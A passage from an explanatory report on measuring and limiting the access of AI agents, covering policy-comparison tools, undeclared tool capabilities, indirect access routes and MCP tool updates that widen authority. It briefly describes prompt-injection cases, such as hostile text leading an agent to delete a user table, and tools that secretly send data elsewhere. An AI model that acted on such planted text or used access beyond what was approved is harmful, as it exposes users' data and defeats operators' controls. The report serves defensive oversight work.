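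Dutta and Moharir wrote a second formula, with penalties and different weights, to test how much the scores depended on the formula. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. With 13 agents, that corresponds to a typical difference of a little under three places. The formulas agreed much less on the five risk labels, such as "Moderate" and "High", giving the same label to only six of the 13 agents. A company that blocked every agent labelled "High" could therefore block different agents depending on the formula it used. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first, and say the labels need calibration, ideally with human reviewers.

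Neither figure tests whether the scores reflect real danger. Both formulas use the same records, so an error in a record would distort both results. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, classifies AgentRiskBOM as an aid to reviewing a deployment. It treats enforcing the decision and checking that the running agent complies with it as separate tasks.

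### Declared and actual capability

Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations, which is its most serious limit. *SkillProbe* (2026), a method for auditing add-ons for agents, compares the set of capabilities an add-on declares, D, with the set its code implements, C. It describes each capability as a resource and a level of access, much like an access pair. The two sets may match, D may contain all of C and more (over-declaration), C may contain all of D and more (under-declaration), or each may contain something the other lacks.

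Comparing an operator's records of a configuration from before and after a change gives the access pairs that are in the new D but not in the old one. The real growth in reach is the set of pairs that are in the new C but not in the old one. The comparison can't show an access pair that nobody has declared, however good the program is. If the support assistant's record contains only "search_docs: read documents", it will be the same after Change B, and the comparison will show no change. The 33 successful detections aren't evidence about this case, because all 33 edits were to declared fields.

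A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Its author can list the tools it uses, but these lists often appear to understate what the skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers' software could read, only 770 had a tool list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The rate was 88% on one marketplace and 31% on the other, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many of the 770 came from each. A language model inferred the actual capabilities from the files and will have made some mistakes.

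Pandey and colleagues contrast this with phone apps and browser extensions, whose developers tend to request more permissions than they need. They attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, but a skill's list doesn't restrict which tools the skill can use. In at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools on it. Skill authors therefore have little reason to make the list complete.

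A tool's description can overstate or understate what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tools with their descriptions and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. Most often the description promised something that the code didn't do. A record based on those descriptions would overstate the agent's reach, and a supplier who corrected a description would appear to have reduced that reach. Undeclared effects are more worrying. Shi and her co-authors give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's city and reports the query to an analytics service.

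Credentials can also give code more access than it uses. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. They sorted database operations into reading, writing and administration, then compared the access specified in each server's set-up instructions with the operations visible in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level of access than the code appeared to need. For 47 servers, they specified full administrator rights or the equivalent, although 31 of these servers contained only commands to read data and add rows.

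The broader permission matters when an agent can write its own database queries, because the credential, rather than the existing code, then limits what the agent can do. In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an administrative credential to a server meant only for reporting. Hostile text led the agent's workflow to choose an administrative operation, and the database carried it out, deleting a table of users' names and email addresses. Their survey couldn't count queries built only at run time, so some of the 207 servers may use more of their access than is visible in their code. It is safer to measure reach by counting everything the credential allows.

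### Reading the code and watching it run

An operator who doubts a declaration can inspect the tool itself. Static inspection examines the code without running it, while run-time inspection runs the tool in an isolated environment and observes what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that does both. Its static part searches code and tool descriptions for telltale patterns, such as a command that starts another program. Its run-time part sends the server malicious arguments while a monitor in the operating system records the programs the server starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

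In a test on nine servers that outside developers had made vulnerable on purpose, static inspection flagged two and run-time inspection flagged all nine. The seven that static inspection missed were all written in JavaScript, and this program's static inspection could read only Python, so the result is weak evidence about static inspection in general. On the two Python servers, run-time inspection gave higher risk scores than static inspection, 48.5 against 29.0 for one and 34.2 against 15.0 for the other.

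The perfect run-time result also needs caution, because five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated software packages. The monitor may have been detecting behaviour that these servers shared rather than their particular flaws. The trial included no harmless servers, so it can't show whether the program would have flagged those too.

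Another of their tests shows the weakness of relying on descriptions. The program searched 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that use misleading tool descriptions, and found signs of a risky capability in 367. The other 124 had no explicit wording for it to find.

Static and run-time inspection can miss different things. Static inspection can miss what a tool does through an outside library, or what an agent asks it to do with a newly written query. Run-time inspection covers only the behaviour that the test triggers. After Change D, a test that never filled in webhook_url would show write_note only saving a note, but someone reading the code would find the instruction to send a copy elsewhere.

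Combining static inspection with test runs can produce much stronger evidence. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP tools that could read files outside their proper scope. They chose candidates by static inspection and then ran each one three times. With no sandbox, a hostile request had to return the contents of a secret file the researchers had planted. Inside a sandbox that allowed only the files the tool should need, an ordinary request had to succeed and the hostile request had to fail. More than a hundred cases passed all three checks, which showed that the excess access was real and that the tools could work without it.

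One of their examples involved Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The tool git_add marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, and a hostile argument could make it mark a secret file from outside the project. git_add doesn't return the file's contents, but a second tool that displays the marked changes does. An inspector who tested each tool separately could easily have missed this route to the file.

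Neither kind of inspection would reliably catch Change B. The search_docs code does not change, and a test run with a test account would show only what that account can open. To find the payroll store, the operator has to query the document system for what the assistant's own credential permits.

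## Calculating the access that a permission change adds

After querying the document system, the operator has two sets of permissions to compare for the search credential, one from before Change B and one from after. Administrators usually write permissions as rules with wildcards and exceptions, such as "read everything under docs/ except the drafts", rather than as plain lists of stores, which would be easy to compare. An edit to one rule can also alter the effect of another. Comparing the wording shows which rules changed, but the operator still has to work out what access the changes add.

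### Policies as sets of requests

An access request specifies who wants to do what to which resource, sometimes with conditions such as the network it comes from. Whatever its wording, a policy allows some requests and denies all others, so we can treat it as the set of requests it allows. The access that a change adds is everything in the new set that isn't in the old one:

added access = Allow(new policy) − Allow(old policy)

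Swapping the two policies gives the access that the change removes. Either result can be empty, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | The change removes nothing | The change removes something |
|---|---|---|
| The change adds nothing | Same access | Narrower access |
| The change adds something | Wider access | Wider in some places, narrower in others |

In many policy languages, a request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. Deleting a deny rule can therefore add access, and broadening a rule can remove it. For example, replacing "payroll" with a wildcard in a deny rule blocks access to every data store, whereas the same edit to an allow rule grants it.

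### Margrave and the teaching assistants

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that performs this subtraction. In the paper's example, an administrator learns that the company is publishing sensitive information on a web page and quickly edits the policy. The information disappears from the page, but the administrator can't easily tell what else the edit changed. Margrave compares the old and new policies and lists every kind of request whose outcome differs between them.

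The main example is a university's policy on grades. Lecturers can view and assign both internal and external (final) grades, and students can receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but the policy's author mistakenly gives them all the rights of a lecturer. Margrave finds eight changes that grant access. Four involve external grades, which the new role should not have affected, so an alert reader can catch the mistake even if nobody has written down what the policy should guarantee.

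The eight changes cover only four access pairs: viewing and assigning each of the two kinds of grade. Margrave lists each pair twice, once for assistants who are also students and once for assistants who aren't, so the number of changes depends on how much detail the policy uses to describe a request.

Margrave compares two policies without checking requests one at a time. It turns each attribute, such as "the role is lecturer" or "the action is assign", into a yes/no variable and represents each policy as a decision diagram. Each node tests one variable, and each path ends in a result such as "permit" or "deny". The diagram stores identical parts once and skips variables that make no difference. Margrave then follows both diagrams together and marks each end point with the old and new results.

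Fisler and her co-authors also tested Margrave on the policy of Continue, a working system for managing academic conferences. The policy has 50 variables, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, but its diagram has only 1,268 nodes. Converting the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. In the worst case, though, the diagrams can grow exponentially. Margrave also covered only part of the policy language XACML, leaving out complex conditions and nested resources such as folders within folders.

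### Amazon's check for new access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, needed a method that could handle wildcards. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes AWS's tool Zelkova, which translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To check whether a change adds access, the solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If it proves that no such request exists, the change adds no access.

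Backes and colleagues give two example policies for a course folder. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X does. X doesn't allow everything Y does, since under Y anyone in the world can read the class roster. Each policy has two rules, so counting rules would not show that replacing X with Y makes the folder public.

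Wildcards make these questions PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. If the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, the answer is "unknown", which means the change may still add access.

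In November 2023, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* announced checks that customers can run before a policy update takes effect to detect whether it is more permissive than the previous version. One of these, CheckNoNewAccess, compares a new policy with an existing one. According to AWS, it returns PASS if it detects no new access and FAIL if it detects any. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes the existing policy as a reference policy, so a security team could also write a policy that grants the most access it would ever allow and compare each proposal with that instead of the version in use.

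A change that adds access to one help article gets the same FAIL result as one that adds access to the whole payroll store. AWS (2024) partly addressed this by adding checks for public access and for access to resources that the customer considers critical. These checks still return only pass or fail, and only for resources that someone has thought to name.

### Counting the added requests

*Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure how much access a policy change adds. It defines a policy's permissiveness as the number of distinct requests the policy allows. Like Zelkova, the paper's program, Quacky, turns policies into formulas, but it passes them to a model counter, which counts all the solutions instead of finding one. To measure a change, the model counter counts the requests that the new policy allows and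 the old one doesn't.

The model counter builds an automaton, a network of states in which each path from start to finish spells out one allowed request. It then calculates the number of paths without listing the requests. A wildcard can match infinitely many names, so Eiers and colleagues cap the length of each name, usually at 100 characters.

A speed test of Quacky used a simple policy with two actions and two resources, one of which ended in a wildcard. When the wildcard could match up to five characters, the policy allowed about 2.2 trillion requests, and Quacky counted them in under a second. An ordinary solver that listed the requests one by one had found 3,125 after 20 minutes.

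Companies rarely publish their access policies, because the policies can reveal how the company works. Eiers and colleagues therefore collected 41 policies from forums where AWS users had asked for help. They generated 546 variants from 29 of these, using three kinds of edit that imitate realistic mistakes: turning a denial into permission for everything else, replacing a list of actions or resources with a wildcard, and deleting conditions.

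| Result of comparing the variant with the original | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The variant allows more | 308 | 56% |
| Both allow the same requests | 156 | 29% |
| The variant allows less | 50 | 9% |
| Each allows something the other doesn't | 32 | 6% |

The edits were supposed to loosen the policies, but more than two-fifths of the variants were not simply looser, so a reviewer who judged such edits by their appearance would often be wrong. Among the variants that allowed more, the average increase ranged from about 50 requests for some policies to a number with over 700 digits for another.

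The analysis ran fast enough to use as a check before a release. Counting the requests that a single policy allows took 10.1 seconds on average for policies on virtual machines, 0.8 seconds for file storage and 0.3 seconds for user accounts. The slowest took 33 seconds. Much of this speed came from replacing action names with ranges of numbers. Without that step, the slowest policy took almost 15 minutes. Comparing a variant with its original took longer, and the averages for the 29 policies ranged from 0.7 to 170 seconds.

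The sample is small and probably unusual, since people who post a policy on a help forum tend to have a problem with it. That matters little for the running times, but it means the shares in the table don't show how often real edits widen access.

### Why a raw count misleads

Most of the requests in these totals are for things that don't exist. Eiers and colleagues model the permissions behind a data breach at the bank Capital One as a rule that allows an account to list and read anything in AWS's file storage. If names can have up to 20 characters, that rule covers about 2.5 × 10³⁶ more resources than a rule limited to one storage container. That is the number of possible names using a set of 66 letters, digits and symbols, and almost none of them belong to an actual file.

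One wildcard can therefore add more requests to the count than a far more dangerous permission. Suppose one change lets an agent read any file in a folder of old press releases, where each file name has ten characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit. This adds 36¹⁰ requests, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A second change lets the agent delete the customer database. This adds only one request, so a reviewer who started with the highest count would review the press-release change first.

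The same distortion affects the built-in roles that Eiers and colleagues took from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The role with full control of stored files allows about 11 times as many requests as the role that can only read them. Shortening the fixed text before a wildcard by one character multiplies the count by about 256, the size of Quacky's character set, so by this measure one character in a file path matters more than the difference between reading and deleting. Another example comes from Google's cloud service, where the role for viewing stored objects allows twice as many requests as the role for creating them, though neither role includes everything in the other (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022, *Quacky*).

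A real mistake at AWS is a better test of the method than invented cases. In December 2021, AWS updated the policy for its own automated support systems and accidentally added GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. A bot that tracks changes to AWS policies published the update, users objected, and AWS removed the action. Eiers and colleagues calculated the permissiveness of simplified versions of the original, updated and corrected policies.

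| Version | Allowed actions | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They consider this an argument for counting, because removing a less important action, one that describes a batch job, would have left the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. They also write that GetObject raises permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their figures show an increase of about 25%. Nearly all of the update's increase came from actions that AWS kept. One of these, which checks whether a file is under a legal hold, applies to as many possible file names as GetObject does. The count would have drawn attention to the update, but it differs little between the version that alarmed people and the one they accepted.

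The remedy is to count only resources that exist. Eiers and colleagues note that an operator who knows the actual resources can add them to the formula, so that the solver counts only requests involving them. Counting access pairs applies the same restriction by hand. If a folder of press releases is one resource, permission to read it adds one pair, as does permission to delete the database. Treating these two changes as equal is still unsatisfactory, so the pairs also need severity weights.

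The choice of what counts as one resource can change the result. AWS faced this problem with network addresses. Its Zelkova tool treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of addresses, according to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024). But a single office network can contain thousands of addresses, and the paper warns that treating each one as a separate trusted entity can make a policy look public. Similarly, an operator who counted each payroll record as a resource would get a much larger number for Change B than one who counted the payroll store once. Either choice is defensible, as long as the operator uses the same unit for both configurations.

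### Updates that narrow and updates that expand

Knowing whether a change expands or narrows an agent's access can be more useful than knowing the size of the change. Progent, a 2025 system that restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments, separates policy updates that narrow an agent's rights from those that expand them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) lists Progent among recent systems that try to limit agents to the permissions their tasks require, a principle called least privilege.

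An update is safe to class as narrowing if it adds no access. An update that adds some access and removes some should count as an expansion, even if the total falls. Suppose an administrator replaces the support assistant's access to its original document store with access to payroll. The assistant has 3 access pairs before and after the update, but one of the pairs it has afterward is new.

Programs can also propose updates that narrow a policy. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reads a log of an application's past requests, perhaps over 90 days, and tightens the policy to match those requests. The revised policy still allows every request in the log and never allows anything the original didn't. In tests on AWS accounts, the program took less than five seconds per policy and removed up to 99% of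 the allowed actions.

The method assumes that the log contains no malicious requests. That is reasonable for a trial run of an ordinary application, but less so for an agent that reads untrusted text. If a prompt injection had already made the support assistant search payroll, the program would find those searches in the log and preserve the assistant's access to payroll.

Comparing policies in both directions is also useful when a language model writes them. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 loose descriptions of 47 policies and compared its versions with the originals. In most cases, the original and GPT-4's version each allowed something that the other didn't. GPT-4 did much better when the instructions followed a strict format. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a vague request leaves any author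 to guess at the limits.

### Access gained in several steps

So far the calculation covers only what the agent's credentials allow directly, but reach also includes indirect access. For example, if an agent can read a document that contains a database password and has a tool that can log in to the database, it can do whatever the password permits, even though the record of its own credentials may not mention the database.

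If an agent has a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, the tool list is almost useless as a guide to what the agent can reach. The shell is a single entry on the list, but it lets the agent do anything its account on that computer can do, including read the settings files that hold other tools' keys. If the operator removes a tool called delete_file but leaves the shell, the agent can still delete the same files. Eiers and colleagues describe a similar route in the Capital One breach, where the attacker could run commands on a server, gained access to an AWS role, and used that role's broad permissions to list and download stored data.

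An agent can also act through other services, for example by editing a script that runs every night. Similarly, an agent that can start a program under a more powerful account can use that account's permissions. Parisel adds the case of an agent that can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it.

To include these routes, the operator writes them as rules of the form "an agent with all of these access pairs can also bring about this one". Computing the full reach, or closure, then takes four steps:

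1. Start with the access pairs that the agent's tools and credentials allow directly.
2. Look for a rule whose conditions are all in the set but whose result isn't.
3. Add the result to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything.

This calculation resembles following dependencies from a changed configuration item, and it always ends for the same reason. However, a rule here can require several conditions at once, such as having both a password and a tool that can use it.

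The operator needs to run the algorithm on the whole configuration twice, before and after the change, then subtract the old closure from the new one. Running it only on the added pairs would miss combinations of old and new access. For example, a password file is useless to an agent that can't log in anywhere, but if the agent already has a shell, permission to read that file may give it access to an entire database.

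The result is only as accurate as the rules. If nobody knows that a password is in an old manual, no rule will cover it, and the closure will be too small. The closure can also be too large, for example if a rule gives the agent all the permissions of any script it can edit, even though a colleague may review each edit before the script runs.

For companies with many agents, Parisel proposes a similar calculation called effective autonomy, which covers all actions available to an agent or to any other agent it can influence. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, because an agent that receives a task can send back a result containing planted instructions. Parisel describes this as a deliberately cautious estimate and doesn't claim that each path gives real control.

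The calculation is practical to run. With n agents that have m actions each, it compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions, so 50 agents with 100 actions each would need about 24.5 million comparisons. However, Parisel ignores a link if the distance between its actions in the organisation is below a threshold. In Parisel's worked example, one agent reads release decisions that another agent writes, but the link falls below the threshold and is ignored. To measure the full reach, an operator would have to set the threshold to zero.

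### When no algorithm can give the answer

The closure algorithm treats the accounts, resources and rules as fixed. But an agent with enough access may be able to create accounts, write scripts or start other agents, each of which could acquire its own rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general problem in 1976. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that resource. A command checks whether certain rights are present, and then adds or removes rights or creates or deletes rows and columns. They asked whether a particular right could ever appear in a cell where it had been absent.

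They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The table can grow without limit and imitate any computer program, and someone can design the commands so that the right appears only if that program eventually stops. An algorithm that always answered the question would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had already shown is impossible.

The question becomes decidable in more restricted systems. If no command can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite, so a program can in principle check them all, though there may be too many to check in practice. If commands also never remove rights, the four-step algorithm is enough. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question is also decidable when each command makes only one elementary change to the table. In another restricted system, the take-grant model, a few fixed rules govern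 how rights pass between users, and the time needed to answer the question grows in proportion to the size of the system.

Later researchers looked for restrictions that suit real organisations. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues) considers companies where several administrators can each change who has which role, so their changes may combine in ways nobody intended. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) identifies several decidable questions about policies whose environment changes.

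If an agent can create accounts, the operator can assume that the agent already has one account of each kind, with every permission such an account could receive. This may overstate the agent's reach, but it keeps the calculation finite because the operator doesn't have to follow an endless series of new accounts.

*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* contains a different impossibility proof that is easy to confuse with this one. It shows that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt an action outside a given set of permissions. That proof is about what an agent will do, whereas reach is what the surrounding systems will let it do. If the document system refuses all requests for payroll, the operator doesn't need to predict whether the agent will ask.

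### Change B from 3 access pairs to 7

Suppose the support assistant's original document store holds help articles, and the four stores added by Change B hold billing policy, contracts, IT manuals and payroll.

| Access pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tickets | yes | yes |
| Read the help articles | yes | yes |
| Read the billing policy | no | yes |
| Read the contracts | no | yes |
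| Read the IT manuals | no | yes |
| Read payroll | no | yes |
| Write to the notes | yes | yes |
| Total | 3 | 7 |

The change adds four access pairs and removes none. The assistant's tools and its untrusted input stay the same.

In the document system, the change might shorten a rule from "read docs/help/*" to "read docs/*". A solver would immediately find a request that only the new rule allows, such as a request for a payroll file. If names are capped at 20 characters from the same 66 symbols, a model counter would return about 2 × 10²⁷ added requests. The figure of four is more useful to a reviewer, who can read the list and ask why a support tool needs access to payroll.

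The wildcard also covers future stores, which the list does not show. If the company creates a sixth store under docs/ next month, the assistant will be able to read it without any further change to its permissions. The operator therefore has to recalculate the total of 7 when the stores change, as well as when the agent does.

The total also assumes that the new stores don't lead anywhere else. Suppose an IT manual contains a password that gives permission to read and delete records in the customer database. The assistant has no tool that can log in to a database, so the closure still grows by four access pairs. If the assistant already had a shell, the same change would add six, because it could also read and delete customer records.

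### Two meanings of "blast radius"

Engineers often call the damage that a failure or a stolen account could cause its blast radius. Writers on agents have adopted the term but don't agree on how to measure it. For Jarmak, blast radius follows from an agent's effective capabilities, which makes it similar to reach. On that view, Change B enlarges the blast radius by everything in the four new stores.

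Parisel uses the term for a distance between two actions. He models the company as a tree, with departments branching off from the top and individual resources at the ends. The distance between actions on two resources depends on the lowest branch that contains both. The distance is 1/2 if the resources share only the company, 1/8 if they share a branch one level down, and 1/32 if they share one two levels down. Parisel then multiplies this distance by a number from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are. A company limits a single agent by setting a maximum distance between any two actions in the agent's effective autonomy.

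Suppose the tickets, help articles and notes all belong to the support department and have the lowest sensitivity. The greatest distance before Change B is then 1/8, or 0.125. Payroll belongs to the finance department, and its sensitivity might justify a multiplier of 1.75, the second-highest that Parisel uses. After the change, the greatest distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. Payroll alone accounts for this sevenfold increase, and the other three stores make no difference unless they are even more sensitive.

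The two measures would diverge further if an administrator later let the search credential delete payroll records. The number of access pairs would rise from 7 to 8, but Parisel's distance would stay at 0.875, because reading and deleting payroll are actions on the same resource, at the same distance from everything else. Parisel states that the distance doesn't measure how severe an operation is. A company that used it as its only limit would therefore treat an agent that can erase the payroll store the same as one that can only read it.

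## Tool updates that widen what a tool can do

Comparing permissions detects Change B but misses Change D, which adds an argument to write_note's input schema without changing the assistant's credentials.

An update to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer, shows how much one argument can matter. In version 0.1.34, its tool execute_command accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument called shell, which can be any text and selects the program that interprets the command. The release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present this as a convenience for people who switch between shells such as PowerShell and the Windows Command Prompt. But an operator may have approved the tool along with a policy on which commands it can run. Ameur and colleagues point out that such a policy assumes a particular interpreter, so it no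 longer determines what can run once the agent chooses the interpreter.

### Compatibility and amplification

Suppliers usually check whether an update is backward compatible, so that every call that worked before still works. The Desktop Commander update passes this check. Ameur and colleagues propose a different rule, SchemaCaps, which checks whether an update gives the agent authority that nobody has approved. They call such an update amplifying.

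An argument is authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. Examples are the shell argument and a destination address. Search filters and page-size limits aren't authority-bearing.

Let Calls(S) be the set of calls that a schema S accepts, and let Values(S) be the set of combinations of values that the authority-bearing arguments can take in those calls. An update from an old schema to a new one is then:

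- compatible if Calls(old) − Calls(new) is empty
- non-amplifying if Values(new) − Values(old) is empty

The compatibility test finds calls that the update removes. The non-amplification test subtracts in the opposite direction to find values that the update adds, much like a comparison of two access policies. An update can pass either test and fail the other.

| | Adds no authority | Adds authority |
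|---|---|---|
| Old calls still work | A new optional page-size limit | A new optional shell argument |
| Some old calls fail | An optional argument becomes required | A new required destination address |

An omitted argument also counts as a value, because the tool still has to do something. SchemaCaps uses the schema's default if it declares one and otherwise records the value as "server decides". *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's server. A call to create_repository with only a name creates a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. If an agent composes the call for version 1.4 and a machine still on version 1.3 runs it, the code becomes public.

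### The decision rule

Ameur and colleagues tried to identify authority-bearing arguments by their names, but a quarter of those the method flagged carried no authority, and it missed at least two in five of those that did. By default, SchemaCaps therefore treats every argument as authority-bearing unless the operator has marked it as harmless. When a server publishes a new definition for an approved tool, the rule works through these steps:

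1. If the server's start command or reported name has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the operator's list now marks an argument as harmless that it previously treated as carrying authority, suspend the tool.
3. If the server has dropped the tool's read-only label, or has newly labelled it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend the tool.
4. If the input schema is the same as before, accept the update.
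5. If the old schema has conditions that link arguments to each other, or a reference that leads nowhere, suspend the tool.
6. Suspend the tool if an argument is new and the old schema allowed no undeclared arguments, or if the new schema starts to allow them. Do the same if an argument has become optional, has a different default, newly accepts an explicit "null", or has disappeared after being required or having a default.
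7. For each remaining argument, suspend the tool unless a checking program confirms that the old schema already allowed every value the new one allows.
8. Otherwise, accept the update and add a signed entry to the log.

A proxy, a small program between the agent and the server, hides a suspended tool from the model and blocks calls to it. The operator can then approve the new version, reject it, or restrict the values it may receive.

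Step 5 is necessary because checking arguments one at a time can miss a newly allowed combination. Suppose a tool requires either an id or a full path, and an update drops this requirement. The agent could already omit either argument if it supplied the other, so checking each one separately shows no change. But the agent can now omit both, in which case the server selects what to act on.

A supplier might also try to add authority in two stages, first by making the tool accept undeclared arguments and later by declaring one of them. Step 6 catches the first stage. More generally, Ameur and colleagues proved that a chain of accepted updates adds no authority if the checking program is right about each update.

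The checking program is the weak point because no program can compare every possible pair of schemas. Ameur and colleagues tested an existing checker on 314 pairs in which the new schema allowed something extra. It wrongly passed 37 of them, but none after they added safeguards. The rule also needed fixing. On a benchmark of 600 generated updates, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. The current version accepted none of these, but it suspended the tool for 123 of the 270 updates that added no authority.

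### Widening in 604 real releases

To see how often real updates widen a tool, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. The packages were official reference servers and the most downloaded third-party servers that would list their tools without real credentials. Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive releases.

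Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened the tool in at least one way. In 167 cases the supplier added an argument to a schema that had rejected undeclared arguments, in 134 an argument began to accept a broader range of values, and in 129 the schema began to accept undeclared arguments. Some changes did more than one of these.

The 412 include many harmless additions, because this count treats every argument as authority-bearing. For a stricter count, two of the researchers separately judged 176 cases by what the arguments do. They agreed on 84%, and a third researcher decided the rest. By this count, at least 76 compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument.

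Two packages produced 62 of the 84 changes that the name-based method flagged. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and the other, which tracks software errors, added a regional web address to 15. All 84 changes came from third-party servers, and the researchers confirmed 66 of them. When they repeatedly resampled the packages, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The study therefore shows that such updates happen, but not how often they happen across MCP servers in general.

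*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced a larger sample, 515 servers, through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The study sorted the changes by type, such as a new argument or a reworded description, but didn't examine whether the tools had gained authority.

### What current software does

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for risks. They ran four against a test server and assessed the other four from source code or documentation. The test server updated its read_file tool mid-session, dropping a restriction on which files the tool could read and adding a webhookUrl argument, but kept the tool's name and description.

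The researchers could determine how six products handle the update, and none of them required a new approval. The code editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code link approvals to the tool's name, which the update doesn't change. The scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions. The researchers couldn't determine how Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor handle the update.

The Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building agents, can report that a tool's definition has changed if the developer turns on this check. The application has to store the approved version and decide how to respond to a difference, according to the source code shown by the security company Socket.

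The survey didn't cover OpenAI's stricter arrangement for company workspaces in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of each server's tools and inputs, taken when an administrator first approves the connection. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews them, with the differences displayed, but administrators aren't alerted when a review is due.

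### Hashes and signatures

OpenAI's snapshot is a form of pinning, in which the client stores the approved definition, or a hash of it, and requires new approval if the server later sends a different definition. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that every client should pin definitions, because under MCP a user in effect consents to a tool's name, and the server can keep that name while changing everything else.

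*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) adds signatures to tool definitions. The supplier signs each version of a definition. The client checks the signature, then compares the version number and hash with those it has stored. The user must approve any new version, as well as any new content under an unchanged version number, which suggests tampering. The signature establishes who published the definition, so it is a stronger check than SchemaCaps's comparison of the server's name and start command.

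MCP itself has been slow to adopt such checks. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) records that a proposal for pinning by hash was still open at the start of May 2026. In August, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a draft standard that includes signed tool definitions.

The main drawback of pinning is the number of approvals it requires. Ameur and colleagues calculated how many each rule would have needed for existing tools in their sample.

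| Rule | Requires a new approval when | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything changes, including the description | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The update adds authority, or the check can't rule it out | 645 |
| Compatibility | Some old calls might fail | 617 |

Every rule would also require approval for the 907 added tools. SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule require almost the same number of approvals, but for different updates. The compatibility rule accepts all 412 compatible changes that widened something, while SchemaCaps stops them all. SchemaCaps also accepts 323 changes that break old calls without adding authority.

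The one clear advantage of pinning the whole definition is that it catches new descriptions, which can contain planted instructions. SchemaCaps accepts an update that changes only the description. An operator who distrusts a supplier's text could add a check on descriptions, but 807 of the 2,004 approvals were for changes to a description or title alone. Even 645 approvals may tire reviewers, and nobody has measured how many of them a real operator would consider unnecessary.

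### The precedent of browser extensions

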